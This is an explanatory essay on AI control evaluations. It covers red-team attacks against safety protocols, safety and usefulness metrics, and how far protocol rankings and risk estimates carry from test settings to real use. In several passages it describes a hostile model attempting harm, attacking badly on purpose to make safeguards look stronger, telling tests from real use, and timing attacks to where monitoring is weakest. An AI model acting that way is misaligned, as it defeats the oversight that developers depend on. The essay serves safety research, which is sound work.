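# What transfers from AI control evaluations: rankings of protocols and absolute estimates of safety

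## What does an AI control evaluation measure, and what might be inferred from it?

AI control is a field of AI safety research that studies safeguards for AI systems whose aims may differ from those of their developers. Filan (2024), introducing a podcast interview with the control researchers Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, described the goal as making sure that AI systems could not take over the world even if they tried. Alignment research instead tries to build systems that pursue the goals their developers intended. A company might well rely on both, since alignment can fail without anyone noticing.

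In AI control, a protocol is a fixed set of safeguards and rules under which an AI model works. Many of the safeguards are familiar from other kinds of security work, such as limits on what a system may access, a second system that watches the first, and human approval for actions that matter. Researchers test a protocol with a control evaluation. They give a model ordinary work to do under the protocol, have it try to cause a specified harm along the way, and count how often it succeeds. Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026) write in *Simulated Control Evaluations* that the test measures whether safeguards hold against a model that is "intentionally trying" to cause undesired outcomes.

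Control evaluations take place in an artificial workplace, with invented tasks and harmless stand-ins for real harm. A test that is good enough to show which of two protocols is better may be little help in estimating how likely a disaster is, which a developer wants to know when deciding whether to use a dangerous model at all.

### Why assume that the model is hostile?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, explains its work on control by saying that nobody can currently guarantee that a highly capable system will act as people intend. Good behaviour in a test is a reason to trust a model only if the model behaves the same way elsewhere, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the ability to tell tests from real use among the deceptive capabilities for which evidence is growing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper,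 Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes behaviour that undermines control as already a major practical challenge to safety testing.

A control evaluation avoids part of this difficulty. The researchers have told the model to do harm, so it has no good behaviour to fake, and they measure whether it can do the harm, whatever its inclinations. But the model could still attack badly on purpose, making the safeguards look stronger than they are. *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, a post from Redwood Research, the research organisation behind much of this work, therefore recommends training the model on the harmful task until its performance reflects its real ability.

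The same post compares the approach to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Safeguards that suffice against a model that knows them in detail and attacks consistently will also suffice against a confused or half-hearted one. The approach is also practical, because researchers can measure fairly directly whether a model can carry out a given harmful plan but have no good way to measure how cleverly it would plan on its own. They therefore have people do the planning and assume the worst case.

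Researchers limit this pessimism by counting the share of attack attempts that succeed. If they assumed that the model would always find the most damaging action available, a single successful attempt would put a protocol's safety at zero and leave nothing to measure. Redwood Research uses this share both to estimate risk conservatively and to guide improvements to safeguards. The first use depends on the size of the risk, while the second depends on how safeguards rank against each other. Exaggerating the attacker's ability raises the risk estimate, which is the prudent direction in which to be wrong, but it can also distort the ranking. According to the post, safeguards that work only against a less than perfect attacker come out undervalued, and some of them may be well worth using against the models that companies actually run.

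### Two teams, two numbers

In a control evaluation, a blue team designs the protocol, and a red team plays the attacker by preparing a model and planning how it will attempt the harm. Both teams work within a setting, which consists of the test's tasks, tools and scoring rules. UK AISI's *Introducing ControlArena* (2025), which announced a software library for such experiments, describes a setting as a simulated environment with two kinds of task. Main tasks are legitimate work, such as updating the configuration of a cloud service, and side tasks are harms, such as weakening that service's security. BashArena, a setting built at Redwood Research, has 637 main tasks and four side tasks.

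The red team can prepare extensively. According to Redwood Research, it can study the kind of inputs the model will receive, rehearse against parts of the protocol and calculate how often to attack. It is not allowed to see the particular inputs used in the evaluation, so the model still has to adapt the red team's plan to the situation it encounters.

The researchers then test the blue team's protocol in two sets of runs. One set uses the attacking model and measures the failure rate, which is the fraction of attempts at harm that succeed. The other uses an honest model and measures usefulness, or how much of the intended work gets done. Redwood Research's *BashArena and Control Setting Design*, published in December 2025 by Adam Kaufman and James Lucassen, gives a scale for usefulness on which a weaker model that the developers trust scores 0 and the stronger, untrusted model scores 1.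 If the weaker model passes 40% of the checks on its work, the stronger one 60%, and the protocol as a whole 55%, then usefulness is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.75.

The failure rate needs more care than its simple definition suggests. It depends, for one thing, on how much checking the protocol may spend, so Olmo and colleagues fix the share of innocent runs that the safeguards may flag for inspection (5% in their main comparison) before they compare anything. They also follow a convention in the field and report a somewhat different quantity, called safety:

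safety = share of attempts caught / (share caught + share that succeed uncaught)

If attempts are alike and independent, safety is the chance that an attacker who keeps trying gets caught before the first success. Suppose a protocol catches 60 attempts in 100, 10 succeed, and the other 30 fail without being caught. Its failure rate is 10% and its safety is 86%. A second protocol catches 30, 6 succeed, and 64 fail without being caught, so its failure rate is 6% and its safety is 83%. The second protocol does better against a single attempt but worse against an attacker who keeps trying, so even within one setting, which protocol is safer can depend on the measure.

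Each protocol's failure rate and usefulness score place it on a chart, with safety (here the share of attacks that do not succeed) on the vertical axis and usefulness on the horizontal axis. Suppose protocol A has a failure rate of 2% and a usefulness of 0.5, B has 8% and 0.9, and C has 10% and 0.7. B dominates C, which means that it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one, so there is no reason to choose C while B is available. A is safer than B but less useful, so the choice between them depends on how bad a successful attack would be. A and B form the safety-usefulness frontier, the set of tested protocols that no other tested protocol dominates.

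### From an order to a probability of catastrophe

A developer could draw any of the following conclusions from such a chart. They run from weakest to strongest.

1. Order: A fails less often than B.
2. Dominance: B is both safer and more useful than C.
3. Ratio of failure rates: A fails a quarter as often as B.
4. Difference: out of every 100 attempts, six fewer succeed under A than under B.
5. Failure rate in use: at a company that adopts A, 2% of attempts at harm would succeed.
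6. Probability of catastrophe: with A in place, the chance of a disaster over some stated period is such and such.

Order, dominance, ratio and difference all follow from the numbers measured in the test, give or take sampling error, but some may hold in real use while others don't. If every failure rate were twice as high in practice, A would fail 4% of the time and B 16%, so the ratio would stay the same and the difference would double. If every rate were instead five points higher, at 7% and 13%, the difference would stay the same, but A would fail more than half as often as B instead of a quarter as often. A difference is therefore not strictly a stronger claim than a ratio. It is higher in the list because it counts harms prevented, and that count depends on how common failures are. Claiming that both the ratio and the difference carry over amounts to claiming that the failure rates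 themselves do, since 2% and 8% are the only pair with that ratio and that difference.

Estimating the probability of catastrophe from a failure rate in use requires information that no control evaluation provides: how likely the model is to be hostile (evaluators assume that it is), how many attempts it would make before someone stopped it, and how often a successful attempt would end in disaster.

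Some accounts move rather quickly from test results to claims about failure rates in use. The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says that control evaluations produce a probability estimate, which developers can use to set thresholds such as a less than 0.1% chance of data theft over the whole period of use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) calls the rate at which models get past controls "a direct measure" of the real opportunity that remains. The paper is referring to tests of a company's full set of safeguards, so this reading is more defensible than it would be for tests in a general-purpose setting. But it is still a claim about the failure rate in use, and whether the evidence supports it depends on what changes between the test and actual use.

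The most important changes are that the protocol will run in a different setting, on a different mix of tasks, and eventually with stronger models.

At least one study has measured how well safety scores transfer to a new setting. Olmo and colleagues used the safety scores of five monitors (models that look for suspicious behaviour in another model's work) in BashArena to predict the same monitors' scores in another setting, LinuxArena. The typical error was about 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100. When they simulated the tests with LinuxArena's own tasks, the error fell to 3.6 points. LinuxArena was only a stand-in for real use, so these figures measure the error in predicting scores from one artificial workplace to another. The error in predicting safety at a real company could be larger or smaller.

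The overall failure rate is an average, so a different mix of tasks can change it even if nothing else changes. If a protocol fails on 2% of attempts during routine edits and 20% during database work, its overall failure rate is 3.8% when nine in ten attempts come during routine edits, and 11% when attempts are split equally between the two. Variation on this scale is realistic, since the standard deviation of safety across categories of harm in LinuxArena was about 20 points. A hostile model would also have some choice about when to act, and would have every reason to act during the work where the protocol fails most often.

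Stronger future models are harder to account for because nobody can test models that do not exist yet. *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases* (Soto 2025), a talk from UK AISI, lists among the open problems setting a realistic upper limit on the abilities of the red team's model and building test environments that closely resemble real use. Redwood Research says that test settings also go out of date, because smarter models find loopholes that exist only in the test.

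Any of these changes can alter every number without changing which protocol ranks higher, unless it affects one protocol so much more than the other that they swap places. To get reliable numbers, it may be better to repeat the test. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) takes this view of a related kind of test for groups of AI agents, saying that the procedure can be used in a new workplace but must be rerun there, as the benchmark's figures do not transfer.

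### Three views of how far the results reach

Researchers who work on control evaluations have drawn different conclusions about what they can show. An early Redwood Research post on safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) argued that well-run control evaluations could probably show that risk is considerably reduced, for example to a 10% chance of AI takeover if the model is secretly working against its developers. Joshua Clymer wrote *A sketch of an AI control safety case* with Tomek Korbak and others in a collaboration with UK AISI. In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* (January 2025), he reported that he had once expected a control evaluation to deliver "a reliable bound on risk" but no longer did. In their December 2025 post on test design, Kaufman and Lucassen expect only qualitative lessons from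 a control setting, such as which strategies look promising and which parameters matter most.

They disagree partly because they have different tests in mind. The early post imagined a company testing its own protocol in roughly the setting where it would be used, with the models it planned to deploy, after the red team had retrained them to attack. Such a company would not need to extrapolate from weaker models. Kaufman and Lucassen build settings years ahead, for workplaces where AI systems will have more dangerous access and less human supervision than today. They also deliberately leave out cases where simple safeguards are enough and cases where nothing would help. They acknowledge that this makes their work less informative about how well control works overall. Even a carefully measured average failure rate over these cases does not estimate the failure rate of any particular company.

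Clymer's doubts reach further, because they also apply to a company's own test. The tasks may leave out plans that unfold over longer periods than any test can simulate. He does not think experiments can settle all such worries in practice, so a safety case will always contain a fair amount of judgment. He expects the uncertainty to become severe once models match the best human experts and work much faster. The early Redwood post also required judgment at several points, and its 10% was a guess about what future evaluations could show, since no evaluation had yet produced that figure. Clymer differs from the post mostly on how far a safety case can rely on such judgment.

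Kaufman and Lucassen require less of an evaluation, but they still expect a protocol that does well in a realistic setting to do well in reality. Even calling one strategy more promising than another implies that it will do better outside the test.

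## When does a ranking of protocols survive a change of setting?

To see how far failure rates can shift before two protocols swap places, it helps to split each rate into three parts. For a protocol p in a setting e,

log failure rate = a(e) + b(p) + c(e, p)

The term a(e) is the difficulty of preventing harm in setting e under any protocol. The term b(p) is the quality of protocol p, with lower values for better protocols. The term c(e, p) is the interaction, which is how much better or worse protocol p does in setting e than the other two terms would suggest. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a setting that doubles every failure rate adds log 2 to the logarithm of each rate.

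The equation fits any set of failure rates above zero, because the interaction term accounts for whatever the other terms don't. Someone using it therefore makes an assumption about real use only when they claim that the interaction will change little between the test and real use.

### The margin and the interaction

To compare protocols A and B in the same setting, subtract one equation from the other:

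log (A's rate / B's rate) = b(A) − b(B) + c(e, A) − c(e, B)

The difficulty of the setting has cancelled. The two quality terms are the same everywhere, so only the interaction can change the ratio between the protocols when they go from the test into use. If B was safer in the test, it stays safer as long as the interaction turns against it by less than the margin it started with:

[c(use, B) − c(test, B)] − [c(use, A) − c(test, A)] < log (A's test rate / B's test rate)

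The same rule can be stated with ratios instead of logarithms. Suppose protocol A fails 20% of the time in the test and protocol B fails 5% of the time, so A's failure rate is four times B's. B keeps its lead unless the change of setting multiplies B's failure rate by at least four times the factor it multiplies A's by.

| | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | B's multiplier ÷ A's | Safer protocol |
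|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 20% | 5% | | B |
| Use doubles A's rate and triples B's | 40% | 15% | 1.5 | B |
| Use halves A's rate and triples B's | 10% | 15% | 6 | A |

In the middle row, the test's failure rates are badly wrong as forecasts for both protocols, but B is still better, as it was in the test. In the bottom row, A's rate changes by a factor of two, no more than in the middle row, but in the opposite direction to B's, which reverses the order.

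Such a reversal can happen without either protocol getting worse at anything. Suppose A sends every database command to a person for approval but checks code only lightly, while B uses a monitor that checks code well but has little information about what happens inside a database. A fails on 22% of attempts during coding and 2% during database work, while B fails on 3% during coding and 23% during database work. In a test where 90% of attempts come during coding, the overall failure rates are 20% for A and 5% for B. At a company where 60% of attempts come during database work, they are 10% for A and 15% for B, as in the bottom row of the table.

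### Why interactions block extrapolation

Economists face the same problem when they ask whether a programme that worked in a field trial in one region would work in another. *Randomised trials for policy* (Muller, 2014) reviews the literature and concludes, following the methodologists Cook and Campbell, that the fundamental obstacle is interaction. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) similarly traces most such concerns to treatment effects that differ from case to case.

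Muller's equations separate two sorts of background factor. Some affect the outcome equally with and without the programme, and these drop out of the comparison just as a(e) does. Others change how well the programme works. If W is such a factor and δ is the amount by which the programme's effect changes for each unit of W, then

effect in the new population − effect in the trial = (change in the average of W) × δ

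Extrapolation goes wrong only when both factors in the product are nonzero. In the database example, W, the share of attempts made during database work, rises from 0.1 to 0.6. A's failure rate is 19 points above B's in coding and 21 points below it in database work, so δ is −40 points. Multiplying the 0.5 rise in W by δ gives −20 points, which turns B's 15-point lead into a 5-point deficit.

The factor that matters may be one that nobody considered part of the programme. Muller describes a trial in Kenya in which Bold and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 192 schools to receive an extra contract teacher through a charity, one through the government, or none. Test scores rose in the schools where the charity ran the scheme, but the scheme had no significant effect where the government ran it. A protocol that relies on people to review suspicious actions could have a similar problem if researchers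 review them in the test and busy employees review them at the company.

When evaluators know the relevant factor, they can correct for it by measuring failure rates separately for each kind of work and averaging them using the company's own mix. In the database example, this gives the correct rates of 10% and 15%. But according to Muller, researchers must know the interacting factors in advance and observe them in comparable form in both places. The trial must also include every combination of those factors found in the new population, and nothing else that differs between the two places may alter the effect. Where researchers lack this knowledge, he writes, a forecast for a new population is "a matter of luck". Repeating the trial elsewhere helps only if the new sites differ in the factors that matter, and researchers cannot choose such sites without some idea of what those factors are.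 He recommends that anyone advising on policy assume there are interactions unless the evidence suggests otherwise.

Muller is mostly concerned with whether an effect keeps its size, but a ranking requires only that the effect keep its direction. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, whose work he reviews, distinguishes these two claims but argues that both need a great deal of background knowledge. Political scientists also treat them separately. According to *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), Egami and Hartman have proposed methods for carrying over an effect's size and its sign. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, have developed a formal framework for accumulating evidence across studies.

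The weaker requirement can make it unnecessary to know the company's mix of work. If B had failed less often than A in both coding and database work, no change in the mix of the two could put A ahead. A breakdown by kind of work is therefore more useful to someone relying on the ranking than a more precise average. The ranking is guaranteed only for the kinds of work in the test, and only if both protocols face the same mix, which an attacker who adapts to each protocol could prevent.

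### How large are the interactions?

A test in a single setting cannot show whether a ranking of protocols will hold in another, because it cannot separate a protocol's quality from its fit with that setting. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, make the equivalent point about experiments on small AI models that stand in for large ones. A finding about the effect of a change in training carries over if the effect is the same for the large model. Researchers cannot establish this with small models alone, however many experiments they run, so they have to check at the larger scale. The paper cites a case in which small training runs stopped being a valid guide to choosing training data once other training parameters changed.

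Evaluators who want to detect interactions between protocols and settings therefore need to test the same protocols in at least two settings and compare the ratios between protocols as well as the error in each score. Olmo and colleagues found a typical error of about 10 points when predicting safety scores from BashArena to LinuxArena, but that figure doesn't show whether the ranking held. The ranking could have stayed the same if LinuxArena were harder for every monitor, but it might not have if some monitors gained 10 points and others lost 10.

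With several settings, the spread of the ratio between two protocols gives a rough idea of how large a lead is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve centred on its test value, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two. A protocol that led by a factor of 4 in the test would lose its lead in about 2% of new settings, and one that led by a factor of 1.5 would lose it in about 28%. In a long list of protocols, close neighbours would therefore probably swap places often, while the best and the worst would stay well apart.

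This calculation probably overstates how likely the winner is to stay ahead in another setting. If a blue team has refined its protocol in the test setting, or has reported only the best of several attempts, part of its lead likely comes from a good fit with that setting. The lead will then tend to shrink elsewhere, so the margin has to be large enough to cover that loss as well as ordinary variation.

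The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Adding five percentage points to both rates in the example would cut the ratio from 4 to 2.5. That is an interaction on a logarithmic scale but not on a scale of differences, though B is safer on either scale. Ratios also have to shrink as rates approach 100%, since multiplying both rates by six would put A at 120%.

There is still a reason to use ratios: a safeguard that blocks three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, whatever their kind, divides the failure rate by four in every setting. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of this type for treatments that prevent harm, and gives a medical example in which the ratio is the same for patients at low and high risk. It also shows that the ratio is constant only under special conditions. For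 safeguards, the ratio can change between settings when some kinds of attack are easier to block than others, as in the database example.

### What running protocols on the same tasks can and cannot fix

Even within the test, evaluators can only estimate the margin between the protocols, but running both on the same tasks usually makes the estimate more precise. Some tasks offer an easy opening for harm whatever the protocol. If a test happens to include many of them, both failure rates rise, but the margin changes less because the effect shared by both protocols cancels, as a(e) does.

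Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two AI models that answer the same questions, and it applies equally to two protocols:

variance of the difference = (variance of A's scores + variance of B's scores − 2 × covariance) / number of tasks

The covariance is large when the two protocols tend to fail on the same tasks, and zero when they run on separately drawn tasks. If the two scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, sharing tasks halves the variance of their difference, so half as many tasks give the same precision.

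Estimating a difference can take as much data as estimating a failure rate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. With one run per problem, a single model's score has a margin of error of about 8 points. Two models have to differ by about 11 points to be reliably distinguishable if each is tested on its own set of problems, and by about 8 if they share one. So even with a shared set, the difference is about as hard to estimate as a single score, and Wang finds roughly the same in many other tests.

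The advantage of comparing models on the same problems appears when researchers average repeated runs, which removes most of the luck in individual answers. They can then distinguish models whose scores differ by 2 to 4 points. By the same arithmetic, a single score still has a margin of 5 or 6 points, because it depends on which problems went into the set, and more runs don't change that. Wang expects even larger gains when the two systems are similar, as protocols built around the same model often will be.

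Ten protocols make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two pairs would look different even if all ten protocols were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions. Claims that one model ranked above another held up only when the analysis both matched the models question by question and allowed for the number of comparisons. Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing that found typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. At that rate, a gap that looks like three standard errors is really between 1.2 and 1.8 standard errors.

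Similar tasks add less information than the same number of varied tasks. In a reading test with many questions on each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled when he accounted for the grouping. Evaluators can run thousands of attempts in BashArena to estimate the failure rates for its four side tasks very precisely, but they still have only four harms from which to judge how the protocols would compare on a fifth.

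More data of the same kind cannot remove the interaction. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives conditions under which a test score supports conclusions about new cases: the test data must be independent of the systems under test, the cases must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. These conditions are sufficient for comparing systems on further cases from the same population. Conclusions about a different population need additional assumptions, each with its own evidence. Even if unlimited runs established that A fails on exactly 20% of attempts in the test and B on exactly 5%, the order could still reverse at the company that does more database work.

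### Dominance and the choice between undominated protocols

If protocols keep the same order in real use on both usefulness and safety, dominance also holds, because it depends only on which protocol is ahead on each measure. Suppose protocol C has a usefulness of 90 out of 100 and a failure rate of 4%, protocol D has 80 and 1%, and protocol E has 75 and 2%. D dominates E, and C and D make up the frontier. Both would remain true if real use turned failure rates of 1%, 2% and 4% into 10%, 11% and 60%. The same goes for any rescaling of the two measures that preserves the order of the protocols on each. Uneven stretching of this kind shows up as an interaction in the logarithmic equation, but it doesn't change which protocols dominate others.

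A ranking that depends on a tie is more fragile. If two protocols are equally useful in the test and one is safer, the safer one dominates, but even the slightest interaction between protocol and setting could make the other more useful. The developer would then have to choose between safety and usefulness, which the test had not required, although the choice would seldom be hard with so small a difference in usefulness.

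To choose between C and D, a developer needs to know how high their failure rates will be in use, as well as how the protocols rank. Suppose the developer measures usefulness per block of work, the model attempts harm once per block, and a failure is as bad as losing 1,000 units of usefulness. At the test's failure rates, C is worth 90 − 0.04 × 1,000 = 50 per block and D is worth 80 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 70, so D is better. If both failure rates are a hundred times lower in use, C is worth 89.6 and D is worth 79.9, so C is better.

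Both measures rank the protocols the same way in the two cases, and the ratio of the failure rates is also the same. But the better choice depends on whether the harm from C's extra failures outweighs its 10 extra units of usefulness, and that depends on the difference between the failure rates. C becomes the better choice once both rates fall below a third of their test values, a much smaller drop than a hundredfold. Even a test that is perfectly accurate about each attempt could favor the wrong protocol, because evaluators have the model attempt harm every time. If a model in real use made an attempt in only one block out of a hundred, failures per block would be a hundred times rarer.

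Muller discusses a definition of external validity under which a result carries over if knowing the true effect in the new population would not change the decision based on that result. By this standard, a developer can safely carry over the rejection of E, but not the preference for D over C.

A developer could also mix protocols, for instance by using C on a random half of the tasks and D on the rest. If the model cannot detect which protocol is in use, the mixture has a usefulness of 85 and a failure rate of 2.5%, the averages of C's and D's values. Neither C nor D dominates a protocol F with a usefulness of 85 and a failure rate of 3%, but the mixture does, since it is equally useful and fails less often.

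The mixture can lose its advantage over F even if the three protocols stay in the same order. Suppose that in use D fails on 1% of attempts, F on 2% and C on 8%. The mixture then fails on 4.5% of attempts, more than twice as often as F. Whether mixing is better depends on how far F's failure rate is from each of the other two, which a ranking doesn't show. Knowing the failure rates themselves isn't necessary, though. If every rate were ten times lower in use than in the evaluation, the mixture would still be better, failing on 0.25% of attempts compared with 0.3% for F.

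## How often do rankings hold in other tests of AI systems?

AI researchers have often run the same models through two or more tests, and comparing the results gives some idea of how large interactions are in practice. The best evidence that a ranking can stay the same even when scores change comes from image classification.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used for well over a decade to compare image-recognition models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. They then tested more than 60 existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points,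 which they equate to roughly five years of progress, but the models' ranking barely changed.

| Model | Accuracy, old test | Accuracy, new test | Rank, old test | Rank, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The winner did lose its place, but to a model that had been only 0.4 points behind it, and on the new images the two are level to one decimal place. Over the whole group, old accuracy predicted new accuracy closely:

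new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope is greater than 1, so the stronger models lost slightly less. That counts against the idea that years of tuning on the same images had inflated the scores, because later models had the most opportunity to benefit from such tuning and should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest images in their pool. So a blue team that refines its protocol in one setting won't necessarily lose its lead in others, though BashArena's four side tasks are probably much easier to overfit than thousands of photographs.

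The logarithmic equation still has an interaction here, because AlexNet's error rate was 2.5 times PNASNet's on the old images and 2.0 times on the new ones. The order would have reversed only if that ratio had fallen below 1.

Larger changes of data have given similar results. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) compared 16 networks on 12 other datasets, including pictures of food, aircraft and textures, after adapting or retraining the networks for each one. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the networks' order as almost perfectly preserved. They also report that Salaudeen and Hardt took six well-known learning algorithms that had raised accuracy on ImageNet, trained them on an alternative dataset called ImageNot, and found similar gains.

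The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka use this evidence to argue that researchers can infer from ImageNet which of two models will do better on a broad class of other image tasks. This inference assumes only that the order of the models stays about the same, which it does across those tasks. Predicting a model's error rate from its ImageNet score would require the score itself to stay about the same, and it doesn't. They add, following Salaudeen and Hardt, that order is enough for tracking engineering progress.

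The argument depends on evidence that rankings are stable in the field concerned, so it doesn't show that rankings carry over in general. Even for ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka note that small corruptions of an image can cause sharp drops in performance, which leaves some doubt about the range of conditions over which rankings stay stable. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) corrected the labels and rescored existing models. Old scores predicted corrected scores well among the weaker half of the models but less well among the stronger ones, so a small lead at the top of the old table had become poor evidence of a better model.

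### Rankings of AI agents

Accuracy fell in the 2019 study, but Recht and colleagues wrote that the relative order of the models was "almost exactly preserved". *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the study for the result that "ranks fall under modest distributional shift". It uses the citation to support a broader claim that leaderboard rankings of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) do not carry over to new conditions. Because the 2019 study doesn't support that claim, it has to rest on the paper's other evidence.

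Most of the other evidence consists of rank correlations. A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The figures below are Spearman correlations unless they are labeled as Kendall's. For a Kendall correlation, the share of pairs that both orderings put in the same order is (correlation + 1) / 2, so a Kendall correlation of 0.8 means that the two orderings agree on 90% of pairs.

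Bandel and colleagues tested agents on six quite different benchmarks, and Patel and colleagues report that the rank correlations between those benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), Bandel and colleagues compared five agent architectures and five underlying models. An architecture here is the software that organises a model's work, so it is the nearest thing in this literature to a protocol. The choice of model accounted for more of the variation in overall performance than the choice of architecture did, although the architecture still mattered for any given model. The range of 0.32 to 0.85 does not separately show how well the order of the architectures held across benchmarks for a fixed model.

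The other figures come from a competition with 149 teams, in which the organisers compared the public leaderboard with a hidden evaluation. The rank correlation was 0.69 among the 20 teams compared on the planning track and −0.13 among the 13 on the execution track. Patel and colleagues treat the execution result as only suggestive, because its margin of error runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. The planning ranking held moderately well even though average scores fell by 11.3 points in the hidden evaluation. The correlation might have been higher if the public scores had been more fine-grained, since the 20 teams had only eight distinct scores among them.

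*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found much more stable rankings, but under a milder change. Ndzomga looked for small sets of tasks that would predict an agent's result on a whole benchmark, and tested them on agents whose results had played no part in choosing the tasks, including later agents and agents built with unfamiliar software. Across eight benchmarks, the best rank correlations stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less reliable. They explained 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest case, 65% for unfamiliar software and 54% when the agents were split at random. On one benchmark of web tasks, the predicted scores for unfamiliar software were worse than guessing the average, yet the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

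This is the asymmetry that Freiesleben and Zezulka describe, but the study's design makes it more likely to appear. The small set is part of the benchmark whose result it predicts, so some of the agreement arises because the two share items.

Ndzomga's method for choosing tasks also helps explain why a test can rank agents well but estimate their absolute performance poorly. He keeps only tasks with past success rates between 30% and 70%, since a task that every agent passes or every agent fails cannot distinguish between them. This cuts the number of tasks by 44 to 70%. The average score on the remaining tasks is a reasonable basis for comparing agents but a poor estimate of the average over all tasks. The same is true of the control settings that Kaufman and Lucassen narrow down in a similar way.

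### When only the test procedure changes

The largest reversals in ranking come from a study that changed the testing procedure but kept the questions the same. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. They ran each benchmark first with its own procedure and then with a standard one for wording the prompts, generating the answers and marking them. The rank correlations between the two procedures ranged from −0.47 to 0.73, and nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark.

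Often the original procedure had failed to measure a model's knowledge. On one benchmark, the software cut off the output at the first line break, before the model Qwen3.6 had given any answer. Letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 points. On another task, the scoring rule ignored answers that the software couldn't read. Only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers were readable, and both were correct, so it scored 100%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would have given it 0.2%.

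Harder photographs lower every model's score by a similar amount, but a fault like these can sharply lower one model's score without affecting the next model's. In the logarithmic equation, nearly all of the fault's effect is in the interaction term. Luck in the choice of questions does not explain the results either. When Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions, each move of three or more places in the ranking kept its direction at least 97.7% of the time. They don't claim that their standard procedure is the correct one, since several of its choices have defensible alternatives. A reader of either ranking therefore needs to know how the testers made those choices.

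Two of the benchmarks include tasks on rating the severity of software vulnerabilities and on identifying attackers. The Kendall correlations between the two benchmarks were 0.29 for the first task and 0.24 for the second, so they ranked only about 65% and 62% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Berriche and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to differences in scoring, such as whether a partly correct answer earns partial credit.

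They also found that a single underlying dimension accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across all 23 tasks. Models that were strong or weak on one task tended to be so on the others, but the order of particular models varied from task to task.

### From one source of data to another

Even when the procedure is fixed, a ranking can hold on one new source of data and not on another. In *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, Hanson and Jha (2026) trained 11 image models to spot abnormalities in pictures from a hospital in Norway, taken by a camera that the patient swallows. They then ranked the same trained models on pictures from Germany and from a hospital in Delhi, using only the eight categories common to all three sources. The Norwegian ranking had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the German ranking and 0.19 with the Delhi ranking. The best model in Norway was also best in Germany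 but came fifth in Delhi. The best model in Delhi had come seventh in Norway and ninth in Germany.

Hanson and Jha conclude that a ranking's value depends on the target, and that a hospital cannot tell from the ranking alone which kind of target it is. The warning is fair, but the evidence that the two targets really differ is weak. With 11 models, the margin of error around the correlation of 0.19 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.7. The two halves of the Norwegian data correlated at only 0.57, so changing hospitals does not explain all of the instability. Hanson and Jha also advise caution about individual correlations.

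They repeated the exercise with 11 models trained on a different collection and got −0.21 between Delhi and Germany. These models were variants of only two designs, and eight of them scored within about 0.01 of each other on the German pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their other experiments, retraining a model from a different random start typically changed its score by about that much, so the order of those eight was unlikely to be stable on any set of pictures.

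Control evaluations use invented tasks to predict results in real work, and the closest parallel is a study of library cataloguing. In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) ranked 24 embedding models, which turn text into numbers that other software can sort and compare, by how well a simple classifier could identify a text's subject from those numbers. He ranked them first on 62,899 documents he had assembled, which language models had written on assigned subjects, then on passages from real books and on records from university library catalogues. The ranking on the synthetic documents had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the one on books and 0.77 with the one on catalogue records.

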